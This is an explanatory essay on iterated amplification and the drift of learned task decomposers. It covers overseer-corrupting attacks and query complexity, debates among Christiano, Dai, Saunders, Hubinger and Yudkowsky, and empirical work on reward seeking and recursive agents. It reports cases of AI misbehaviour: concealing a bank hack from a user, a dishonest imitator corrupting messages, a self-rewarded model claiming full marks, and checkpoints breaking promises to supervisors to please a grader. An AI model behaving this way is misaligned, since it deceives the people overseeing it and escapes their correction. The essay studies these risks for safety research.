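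His solution depends on giving every query a level of complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual, and let k⁰ be the level below which queries are too simple to split further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, and agents can always split a query above k⁰ into simpler ones, then a group can handle a very complex query without any member reading something complex enough to be an attack. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack. Meta-execution offers a way to split queries, because its agents can pass on pointers to text they have never read.

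### How simple is a simple question?

Christiano measures complexity by how likely a query is to come up by chance. He imagines picking queries at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters 5% of the time, ask about something in his own life 2% of the time, and so on. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the query Q, then its complexity is

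k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, a query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. The measure reflects how much searching it would take to come across a query, not how hard the query is to answer, so "What makes a life go well?" counts as simple.

Half of the time, the random process generates a query and then picks one of the subqueries that arise in answering it. Suppose each query has N subqueries, and that a particular subquery Q′ could have come from any of the parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Then

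μ(Q′) > Σμ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The 2 is there because the process uses this strategy half of the time, and the N because it picks one of N subqueries. So Q′ is simpler than all of its parents as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their total probability. Under that condition, somebody who saw only the subquery would have little chance of guessing which question it came from. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which might help to answer whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

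If N is 16, then 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquery has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. Suppose a subquery has 64 equally likely parents, each with a complexity of 40 bits. Their total probability is 2⁻³⁴, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquery has a complexity below 39 bits. With only 16 such parents, the formula guarantees only a complexity below 41 bits, which is no improvement on the parents' 40. The subquery might still be simpler for another reason, such as being a common question in its own right.

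In the transit example, a subquestion that repeats both proposals in full would fail the test because it reveals the parent question. "Is [first cost] larger than [second cost]?" would pass easily. Any protection therefore comes from removing context. Christiano was sure that his definition was wrong and expected to find a better one, but a replacement would probably also have to reward removing context if the aim is to keep complex inputs away from people.

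An advantage of simple queries is that people can test them. Christiano estimates that one person generating a query every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspects that people making a little effort to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He concludes that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack.

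He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between them attacks would start to appear. Both figures are guesses about a thoughtful overseer who knows about the dangers in advance. William Saunders calculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to about 10 words of typical English or 6 pixels of a greyscale image, and 10³⁰ to about 38 words or 24 pixels. So an overseer could safely read a short sentence, but a long one might be unsafe.

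### Skills that need the whole sentence

Some human skills may not survive being split into small pieces. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, gave the example of translation. A bilingual person has learned from a vast number of phrases and their translations, but may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. The French sentence "Il m'a posé un lapin" means "He stood me up", although its literal meaning is about putting down a rabbit. A fluent speaker who sees the whole sentence will recognise the idiom at once, but will answer "rabbit" if given only the word "lapin".

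Christiano thought agents could deal with such cases by reasoning about language explicitly. They could ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, find other sentences that contain it, and check which of its possible meanings fit. In his sketch, Christiano split up a 20-word sentence that Dai had chosen because it was subtly ambiguous. The sketch led to one meaning, but Christiano said agents would have to go "a lot deeper" to find the other meaning Dai had in mind. Agents might still find it, but the example suggests they may need a lot of work to do what a reader does without effort.

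Christiano found more encouraging evidence in a game about images, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate between AI systems. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One might say it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. But the debaters can see the whole picture and know which details to mention. Agents who each see a few pixels would have to search for those details, so the game is better evidence that fragments can support a judgement than that they can produce one.

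Dai's larger concern was that understanding a request might be like translating a sentence. Language is often ambiguous in ways that only a good speaker notices, so a system that splits the work into small pieces would tend to take requests too literally without detecting the mistake. Suppose a mayor asks for the cheaper of two transit designs. A planner who knows that the city has just cut its maintenance budget may guess that running costs matter most. If one agent compares the construction costs and another reads about the budget, perhaps no agent will make that guess.

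He made the same argument about being corrigible. When he tries to be helpful, he builds up a picture of the user from everything he knows, uses it to interpret the request, and balances the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. He can't fully describe how he does any of this. If this knowledge is available only when he considers a whole task, an overseer who never sees a whole task can't apply it.

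Christiano gave an example of how easily a harmless-looking split can go wrong. An agent asks "What does the user want?", receives an answer, and then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. The second question treats the first answer as complete and correct, so the best behaviour might include preventing the user from interfering. Christiano suggests instead asking what the agent should do, given its best guess about the user's values. This leaves room to check the guess and to let the user correct it. He accepts that an overseer needs more than good sense to avoid the first version, and must understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem.

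Christiano did not accept that splitting judgement into small pieces would make a system incorrigible in general. Dai had described an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and said the AI would be incorrigible only if it concealed the hack to prevent the user from correcting it. He hoped that agents could reliably avoid such deliberate evasion even while they understood people poorly, and that further amplification would improve their understanding.

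Dai later said he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible". He had assumed it included the ability to understand a user about as well as a person can. This answers part of his objection, but an AI that wants to help can still do serious harm by misreading a request. Christiano was not optimistic about finding a set of simple responses that would be good at understanding users from the start.

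### An overseer who has forgotten French

Christiano responds to the translation argument by proposing to keep splitting tasks and accept that some abilities will be lost. This in effect replaces the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

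This might be acceptable if the agent could recover the lost skills from outside sources. It could consult dictionaries, translated texts and human translators, and keep what it learned in a memory that later versions could use. Its knowledge of French would then be information it had gathered about the world and could treat with suspicion, instead of part of the way it reasons. Christiano acknowledges that using outside information still means weighing benefits against risks, but he hopes to separate this problem from training the agent. The plan works only if enough impoverished overseers, working together, can become as capable as necessary without getting stuck, a property he calls universality.

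Dai questioned why developers should use the agents at all if they contribute little except an ability to carry out literal instructions, since developers could train a model directly on the outside sources. Dai also objected that consulting outside experts raises the original problem again. A long exchange with a translator could include an attack that corrupts the translator, and the agent may then learn from corrupted answers. A very short exchange may leave out knowledge the agent needs.

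His second objection seems less serious for French than for corrigibility. Millions of translated sentences exist, and an agent can compare the work of many independent translators. There is no equivalent record of what it means to interpret a request helpfully while leaving somebody in control, and experts disagree about this more than they do about French.

Saunders suggested that preparation could make up for some of the loss. An overseer may see only a few words during a task, but could have spent months beforehand studying AI safety. Researchers could write an overseer's manual that lists ways small queries might be misleading, and test candidates with queries designed to cause mistakes. Dai replied that people who follow such a manual on tiny inputs would be acting as "human transistors", so it might be simpler to write a program.

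Christiano gave two reasons to use amplification even then. The more important is that people might know a procedure that works but is far too slow to run, and distillation could make it practical. The other is that a person's responses to small inputs can still express much more than a hand-written program. The first reason does not require a human, however, because a hand-written H like the ones in the 2018 experiments could be used instead if somebody knew how to write it.

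### High bandwidth, low bandwidth and the lookup table

Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer that people had been discussing as if they were one. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to work on an input, and can read as much of the input and the answers to any subquestions as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer only sees inputs from a small, finite set. This limit applies to the original question and to every answer from a helper.

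Because the set of possible inputs is finite, researchers could record a person's response to each one and then replace the person with a lookup table. Recording responses to 10⁸ inputs at 30 seconds each would take about 500 working years. At 100 bytes per response, the table would take up only 10 gigabytes. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts a task could be accomplished by consulting such a table many times should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could accomplish it.

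Reducing a person to a lookup table is less damaging than it sounds, since a computer's processor also follows a small set of fixed rules and can run any program. But someone has to write the program, and a low-bandwidth system likewise needs a method for combining millions of tiny responses into good judgement. The person's intuition can't supply that method, because each entry in the table is too small to draw on it.

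Saunders therefore thought it inaccurate to describe this version of the scheme as an AI that learns to reason from humans. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would then learn from that. Before training began, they would need an effective and corrigible way to split tasks, a clearer definition of corrigibility, and a procedure for handling difficult philosophical questions. A high-bandwidth overseer could leave more of this work until it was needed, because a sensible person with a summary of the relevant facts can often make a good decision without a theory of how to make decisions.

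But high bandwidth brings back the danger that Christiano wanted to avoid. One corrupted copy could corrupt others, and more copies make it more likely that at least one becomes corrupted. According to Saunders, Christiano considered low bandwidth the most likely solution but thought that other safeguards might make the final, distilled agent secure even if its overseer was not. Saunders thought high-bandwidth oversight might be useful as a temporary measure for limited tasks.

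Saunders also warned against combining arguments that apply to different versions of iterated amplification. Someone might find the approach plausible because they picture a competent person with an afternoon to think, and then become more confident because Christiano believes it can work. But the version Christiano thought most likely to work was the one with the lookup table. Saunders became more nervous about the approach after he understood this.

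### Explicit and messy cores

Christiano calls a set of simple questions a "core" for reasoning if a system can build any amount of sophisticated behaviour by using people's answers to them often enough. If people are capable of unlimited intellectual progress, such a core must exist, since it could consist of every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. Finding a small core is much harder, and he thinks it probably requires a better understanding of intelligence.

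Christiano saw two ways this could turn out. Researchers might discover an explicit core, a set of principles that they understand and can write down. He thought this was the most likely way for the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to prove useful. The core would describe how to answer questions such as which theory of decision-making is correct, but would not contain the answers themselves. The alternative was a messy core, made up of responses that are learned from people and that nobody can reduce to principles. He gave each possibility about a 50% chance, assuming that amplification works well.

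An explicit core would make the system easier to analyse and probably much easier to verify. With a messy core, researchers could read any single response and still not know why the responses together produce good reasoning, or whether they always will.

Neither core has to resemble how a person would approach a problem. Planners who compare two transit designs think about riders, money and disruption, and use experience they can't entirely explain. An explicit core would replace this with general principles of reasoning, while a messy core would use human responses to fragments so small that no planner would normally consider them separately. A decomposition can therefore be fixed, and even consist entirely of people's answers, without being the one a person would choose. Preventing training from changing it would preserve whatever people had approved, but wouldn't bring it closer to how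 a person would approach the problem.

### Can a low-bandwidth system compete?

Dai also worried that splitting judgement into small pieces could make a system harder to train. A network can learn to translate from pairs of sentences without knowing any linguistics, but a team that translates by explicit reasoning needs linguistics, and distillation then has to teach the model that linguistics as well. In his second example, a model has to predict some property of a molecule. An ordinary network might learn useful patterns from measurements, while an amplified team might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, or even rediscover quantum mechanics first.

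Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification, and that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task. He thought the team could also use patterns that predict well for no reason anyone can see, but would then need a separate argument that those patterns were safe. The translation example is now somewhat less convincing, because language models can both translate and explain grammar. The molecule example holds up better, because a pattern that predicts well may still have no explanation simple enough to split up.

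In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses each proposal partly on training competitiveness (roughly, the resources needed to train a system this way) and performance competitiveness (roughly, how capable the trained system is). Dai's examples are mainly about training competitiveness, while an overseer who has forgotten French is a problem for performance competitiveness.

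In a 2019 exchange with Dai, Hubinger had already said that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, though it would be nice if it worked. He didn't give his reasons there, but he said the competitiveness of his own scheme, which trains a model to approximate HCH, would depend mostly on how competitive HCH is and how much overhead oversight adds. An HCH made of low-bandwidth overseers would presumably be at a disadvantage. Dai asked whether anyone had written up the argument and whether Christiano agreed, because he remembered Christiano being evenly split between high and low bandwidth.

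In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger thought it was probably critical to involve people in amplification, at least at the beginning, so that the amplified team would be more capable and better aligned than the model alone. To deal with inputs that might corrupt an overseer, he preferred some form of filtering to restricting everything the overseer reads. Filtering would leave more of a person's judgement intact, but a filter that reads the whole input may itself be corrupted, and one that reads only fragments may miss the meaning that makes the input dangerous.

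## By what steps could a learned decomposition drift from the human one?

A learned decomposer can change every time it trains, unlike a fixed lookup table of human responses. How far it drifts from human decomposition depends on whether each new version learns from demonstrations, from the amplified team's own suggestions, or from scores. In the rules below, H′ₜ is the decomposer after t rounds of training, and Xₜ is the answering model at that point. The situation in which the decomposer has to choose, s, consists of the question and any subquestions and answers so far.

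### Copying people and copying copies

In the 2018 experiments, H′ learned from transcripts of H at work. Written as a rule, that is

H′ₜ₊₁ = the model that best predicts H's choice in s, where s comes up while H works with Xₜ

H′ₜ doesn't appear in this rule, so its mistakes can't enter the training data for H′ₜ₊₁. But people have to keep supplying examples, so developers might be tempted to let the current decomposer produce the next set of transcripts:

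H′ₜ₊₁ = the model that best predicts H′ₜ's choice in s, where s comes up while H′ₜ works with Xₜ

Suppose that each new model matches 98% of the choices it learns from, and that its errors are random and never cancel out. A decomposer trained on human choices every round still agrees with people on 98% of choices in round 20. One trained to copy its predecessor agrees with them on only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, by then. Developers who compared each model only with its own training data would see 98% agreement every round in both cases.

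The true figure could be higher or lower than 67%. If every copy fails on the same few hard choices, agreement stays near 98%, because later copies inherit the errors without adding new ones. If one strange choice leads to situations in which the copy is less reliable, agreement falls faster. Even at 98% agreement per choice, the full split of a question that takes ten choices would exactly match a person's only 82% of the time.

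People could also share the work with the model. Hubinger suggests that the model could take the person's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and considers this effectively the same procedure. Under the assumptions above, whether it is depends on how much of the work people still do. Agreement levels off at about 96% if people make half of the demonstrated choices and the previous model makes the rest, but at about 83% if people make only one choice in ten. Letting the model step in when it is confident could raise these figures, but not if it is confident about mistakes it has inherited.

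Even a decomposer that learns only from people will meet subanswers that no person saw. Suppose planners always ask for costs in today's prices. H′ forgets to do so once, and X replies with a figure in 1995 prices. A planner would notice the problem, but no transcript shows a planner dealing with it, because planners never let it arise. One remedy is to let H′ do the work, then ask people what they would have done at each point it reached:

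H′ₜ₊₁ = the model that best predicts H's choice in s, where s comes up while H′ₜ works with Xₜ

The training examples then cover the situations the decomposer actually gets into, but people have to make sense of half-finished work that they would have done differently from the start.

### Which errors does a good copy make?

An agreement rate counts all errors equally, but in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the type of error matters far more than the number. He was interested in amplification because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no others. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also does something unwanted, such as making the computer's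 memory send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the property the developer wants.

Imperfect imitation may bring the problem back. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that differed from him only in having an IQ 5 points lower. But if we know only that people can't tell a copy from the original, the copy could have any harmful property that people can't detect. Likewise, a decomposer could be a tolerable but slightly worse planner, or it could split questions in a way that looks normal to every planner while wording the cost questions so that one supplier's trains always seem cheaper.

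Yudkowsky doubted that developers could solve this by making the copies more exact. He argued that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them at the task. For example, a Go program that scholars couldn't distinguish from the historical master Shuusaku would be harder to build than one that could beat him. An AI able to imitate people exactly would therefore be very powerful, and developers would need some other reason to trust it.

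Comparing the copy with people might not help much either, because the harmful errors could be rare. Yudkowsky imagined a system that passes a quadrillion messages, where a dishonest imitator could corrupt the system by changing a billion of them, or one in a million. He estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the imitator would take about seven million comparisons with a real person, each requiring a day of that person's thought. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator, though he expected the math to be tricky.

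Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He had two other safeguards in mind. In the first, which he calls informed oversight, a more capable overseer can see some of the model's internal reasoning, so it can tell when the model has chosen an action for a harmful side effect. The second, reliability, means finding the situations in which a model is likely to behave badly, or showing that there are none. With both in place, he expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes but not to pursue anything harmful. He said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either safeguard was impossible.

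This reply makes a 98% copy less worrying, but it relies heavily on the overseer. The overseer in Christiano's scheme is itself an amplified team, so it has to split up questions such as "Does this subquestion favour one supplier?" If the team's decomposer has drifted, the team may also be worse at detecting drift.

### When the team chooses its own subquestions

A bootstrapped decomposer starts from human examples, then learns from the amplified team:

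H′ₜ₊₁ = the model that best predicts what Amplify^H′ₜ(Xₜ) answers when asked "What is a useful next subquestion in s?"

This rule does not include H. People shaped the first decomposer, H′₀, but after that, departing from what people would do does not count as an error. The team is supposed to find better subquestions than its current decomposer would ask on its own.

The question of how each transit design would cope with a flooded tunnel could arise as follows. H′ₜ splits the request for a useful subquestion into two parts: what has gone wrong with similar systems elsewhere, and would any question so far have revealed it? One copy of X replies that a flood closed a tunnel for months, and another replies that none of the questions so far would have revealed this. The team then suggests asking about floods, and after distillation the next decomposer asks about them immediately whenever a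 design includes a tunnel.

H′ₜ might instead ask which kinds of subquestion have changed verdicts in the past. The accurate answer could be that subquestions about cost often have, but that subquestions about which riders each design serves badly seldom have. The team therefore stops suggesting the subquestion about riders. It has taken "useful" to mean "likely to change the verdict", though no agent has made a factual mistake. Planners may want to know who would be badly served even if the answer wouldn't change the verdict.

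Both changes reduce agreement with H, so the agreement rate doesn't show which one people would endorse and which they would object to. A better test is to show people the old choice, the new choice and the reasons for the new one, and give them time to think.

The test can miss drift if people compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose one round changes "Which riders would each design serve badly?" to "Which large groups of riders would it serve badly?", because small groups take so long to list. The next round limits the question to commuters, who make most of the journeys. Planners might accept each change on its own but reject the last version if they compared it with the first, because it leaves out wheelchair users. The team could also win approval for a bad change by explaining it persuasively.

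Random checks would miss some of the changes that people would object to. If 20 rounds produce 400 changes and 20 of those changes are objectionable, an audit of 40 changes picked at random has about a 12% chance of finding none of the objectionable ones. An audit that finds one or two still leaves the rest in place.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how far a system can drift when it judges itself. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and reinforcement learning used those ratings as the reward. The experiment had 60 runs, 30 with each of two wordings of the rating request. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have human-like feelings, another produced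 strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks.

Zhong calls this a toy project, and most of the prompts asked the model about itself, where there is little to check an answer against. An amplified team that breaks down the question of what makes a subquestion useful should be harder to satisfy. Still, the result suggests an easy check, which is to train several decomposers from the same human examples and see whether they still split questions the same way. If they don't, at most one can have stayed close to the human examples.

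It is unclear how long people would remain involved. Hubinger told Wei Dai in 2019 that he expected the human to drop out fairly quickly, and to be useful mostly until the model had learned to decompose properly. Chi Nguyen, who summarised Christiano's agenda in 2020, expected that the AI would probably end up running the amplification and distillation steps itself, because developers who didn't allow this would lose to those who did. Nguyen thought a way to learn decomposition without human involvement might arrive even sooner.

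One reader asked how this could fit with the aim, also in Nguyen's summary, of an AI that people can still correct once it is running. After a certain point the overseer would be another AI, so the reader found it confusing to say that "we" could correct anything. Another reader suggested that people might still be able to stop the process and modify the algorithm, and that the AI would let them. People could then still intervene, but they would also need to know when to do so. If planners no longer read the subquestions, they won't notice that the one about badly served riders has disappeared.

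### Training the decomposer on scores

A decomposer can also learn from how well its choices turn out. The background to this option is Ought's move from what it called factored cognition to factored evaluation. In factored cognition, a team splits up the work of answering a question, and the model learns to imitate the team's answer. In factored evaluation, the model proposes an answer and the team splits up the work of judging it. For a transit design, the team might check the cost estimate, look for missing risks and score the design 7 out of 10. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score highly.

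Dai recalled that Christiano saw a big problem with imitation once the model can no longer match the team, because a poor copy of an expert answer may be worse than a simple answer the model understands. Dai suggested that the team could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. Saunders preferred imitation where possible but thought that some tasks would be much easier with reinforcement learning.

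Saunders, who posts as William_S, set out how the two relate in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019). He used a standard method called REINFORCE. Applied to a decomposer, and with the usual adjustment for an average score, its rule is

θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log p(d | s)

θ stands for the parameters of H′, and p(d | s) is the probability that H′ makes choice d in situation s. The amplified team gives the resulting answer a score r, and people influence this rule only through that score. b is the usual score for such answers, and η is the step size. If the answer scores better than usual, H′ becomes more likely to make the same choice again.

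Saunders compared REINFORCE with a form of imitation in which the system samples many answers, keeps the one the team rates highest and trains the model to give it. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods end up at the answer the team rates highest. Dai and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this didn't sound like imitation, which would copy whatever answer the team gives. Saunders replied that a person could search every possible answer for the best-rated one, and a model imitating them would learn to do the same. Developers could tell people to search less, but he said nobody had worked out what a safe limited search would look like. Imitation therefore keeps the system close to people's methods only if those methods don't include open-ended optimisation.

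Saunders also showed how scores could change the decomposition itself. To judge a move in an Atari game, the team might ask, "What is the most useful information about the consequences of this move?" The model that answers could be trained on how useful its information turned out to be, so reinforcement learning would shape what the team considers when it judges the next move. Saunders noted that the system might learn to decompose problems better than the original humans, but that many such updates might also make it behave very differently from them. He was most optimistic about combining both kinds of training.

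Dai also warned that if some bad answer would fool the team into scoring it highly, long training would eventually sample that answer and make it more likely. Saunders agreed, and thought his version of imitation had the same weakness. He hoped the team could examine answers more thoroughly as training sampled more of them, or reject many good answers to avoid the occasional bad one, but he described both ideas as unproven.

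### What reinforcement learning selects for

Training on scores can also remove the question about badly served riders even if nothing fools the team. Suppose a decomposer asks this question 95% of the time, and a small penalty for each subquestion makes splits that include it score slightly worse on average. In a simple model of selection, a steady disadvantage lowers a choice's log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by the same amount in every batch of training. If that amount is 0.02, the decomposer would ask the question 26% of the time after 200 batches and less than 5% of the time after 300.

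Models of this kind, which come from population genetics, can make useful predictions about real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation for the log-odds of a behaviour, based on how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. After the developers fitted its one learning constant to a single run, the predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A version for behaviours also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or fade under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began. Developers of a reward-trained decomposer might therefore be able to predict which subquestions are at risk.

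They would also have to measure traits that the score doesn't explicitly reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests another tool from the study of evolution, the Price equation, in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with success. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the trait was only correlated with that measure. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in each case. In a decomposer, the question about riders might disappear because it tends to occur in long, cautious splits that score badly for other reasons.

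Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a more general framework. It breaks down a change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that caused it, so that developers can act on the cause. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy mathematical model. For example, training on a medical question doesn't reinforce a habit that helps only with transit questions, but it can reinforce working out what the grader will reward, which can help with both. A decomposer that has to split every kind of question would get about the most varied training possible.

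Unlike the drift in the riders example, seeking reward requires a model to have some idea of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, also distinguishes seeking reward from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A model that reasons about its grader may behave as intended because it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

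Behaviour alone often can't reveal such a motive, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders valued honesty; in the other's, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

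The models came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, but their preferences between parties other than the grader changed little.

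A decomposer with this tendency might ask about badly served riders only because it expects the grader to look for that question. Planners who read its subquestions would see nothing wrong until the decomposer concluded that the grader no longer looked for it. A test based on the method of Højmark and colleagues would give two copies of the decomposer opposite beliefs about the grader and compare their subquestions.

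Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this tendency. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can also train traits that people want. OpenAI reported evidence for this in June 2026, after using realistic conversations to reward qualities such as honesty and openness to correction. None of this work involved a decomposer in iterated amplification, so it is better evidence about what to look for than about how often it would occur.

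| Route | What anchors the decomposer to people | What would reveal drift |
|---|---|---|
| Copying error | New human demonstrations each round, or only the first set if each model copies its predecessor | Comparing its choices with a person's in the same situation, including situations that only the decomposer gets into |
| Self-amplification | The human examples it started from, and people's approval of later changes if anyone asks for it | Showing people the original and current splits side by side, and comparing several decomposers trained from the same start |
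| Reward | Whatever human judgement goes into the score | Tracking how often each kind of subquestion appears, and testing whether the splits change with beliefs about the grader |

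## What happens when models are trained to decompose tasks?

Researchers have trained several language models to split tasks and hand the parts to other models, though not as part of iterated amplification. These systems usually do better than a single model, especially on long documents and tasks with many steps. It is much less clear whether they do better than a good decomposition written by people, because few studies have compared the two.

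### How far fixed decompositions can go

In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, though it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Sandlund puts the first Harry Potter novel at about 100,000 tokens. If each summary reduced 1,500 tokens to 150, a book of that length would need 67 summaries of passages, 7 summaries of those, and a final one.

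Christiano worked on the project, which had a lot in common with iterated amplification. According to Reppert and colleagues, the model learned by copying people and from a reward model of their judgements, and splitting the book made this feedback possible. Someone can check a summary of a few pages without reading the rest of the book. Training changed how well the model summarised, but not how it divided the work.

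A fixed decomposition can also make a model far more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies one to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The researchers gave each agent a single step. Several agents answered each step, and the system accepted the first answer to lead by k votes. It also discarded responses that showed signs of unreliability.

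The voting matters as much as the splitting. Suppose that each agent independently picks the right move 99% of the time and, as a worst case, that all the wrong answers agree with each other. The chance that a vote picks the wrong move is then

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With k = 3, this is about one in a million, so the system would still make about one mistake over the whole puzzle. With k = 4, it is one in 96 million, and the system would have a 99% chance of making no mistakes. Without voting, it would make more than 10,000 mistakes.

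However, the Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split because every step is the same kind of problem and has a definite right answer. Choosing a transit system has no predefined list of steps, and a majority vote wouldn't help if most of the agents made the same mistake.

Reppert and colleagues worked on a less tidy task, answering questions about research papers. They tested their programs on 100 questions from QASPER, a collection of questions about language-processing papers. The simplest program picked the most relevant paragraph and had a language model answer from it, and it was right 38% of the time. A better way of selecting paragraphs raised this to 55%, and adding worked examples to the model's instructions raised it to 69%. They had developed these changes by hand on medical trials, so the improvements carried over to a new subject.

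In another of their case studies, the task was to tell whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The researchers modelled the decomposition on how they reasoned when reading such papers themselves. In the first part, the program listed and described the groups in the trial and asked whether any had received a placebo. In the second, it checked every paragraph for evidence of a placebo, then combined the answers. Accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%, but almost all of the improvement came from the second part. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%. So a decomposition modelled on people's own reasoning can include a part that contributes very little, even if they understand every step.

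### One model at every level of the tree

In Recursive Agent Optimization, Gandhi and colleagues trained one model to fill every position in a tree of agents. The agent at the top can launch copies of itself to work on subtasks, and those copies can launch further copies. Each agent in the tree gets its own reward:

R(X) = s(X) + λ × [s(c₁) + … + s(cₙ)] / n

Here s(X) is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent did its own task X. The subtasks it delegated are c₁ to cₙ, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. An agent that delegates nothing gets no bonus.

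If λ is 0.4 and an agent succeeds after two of its three helpers succeed, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If the agent fails even though all three helpers succeed, its reward is 0.4. The helpers' own rewards follow the same rule. In their main experiments, Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only for long documents, to get the model to start delegating. They set λ to zero for the other tasks because the untrained model already delegated enough to learn from.

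The system tries each task eight times, which produces eight trees. It compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the top-level agents in the other seven trees. This average is the b in the REINFORCE rule.

Training also gives each level of the tree the same total weight, because helpers can greatly outnumber the agents that launched them. If a batch contains 128 top-level agents and 1,280 direct helpers, each helper counts one-tenth as much as a top-level agent.

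Gandhi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The first was a crafting game similar to Minecraft but with made-up recipes, in which an agent often has to make an item's ingredients before the item itself. Easy items need two or three levels of recipes, medium items four to six, and hard items seven to nine. The model trained only on medium items. The second, DeepDive, consists of questions that require a chain of web searches. The third, Oolong-Real, consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games.

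| Task | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% solved | 100% solved |
| Crafting, medium | 87% solved | 98% solved |
| Crafting, hard | 20% solved | 88% solved |
| DeepDive | 24% solved | 40% solved |
| Oolong-Real | 0.203 average score | 0.320 average score |

The result on hard crafting tasks is the most convincing. The single agent's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was large enough for every task, so extra memory doesn't fully explain the recursive agent's advantage. The single agent still solved fewer hard tasks when it had 25 tries and only the best one counted. It solved 48% of them, using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. On hard tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times faster because many of its helpers worked at the same time.

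The other results are harder to interpret. DeepDive had only 50 test questions, so the difference between 12 and 20 correct answers could be partly luck. The recursive agent also took 18 times as long on the questions that both agents answered correctly, because each search usually depended on the one before. On Oolong-Real, the single agent's context window during training was too small for the transcripts, so it learned to search them for keywords, which was fast but inaccurate. Part of the difference therefore comes from the training conditions.

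Splitting a task doesn't help much when the task is short and easy. In a test of finding one relevant email in an inbox, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

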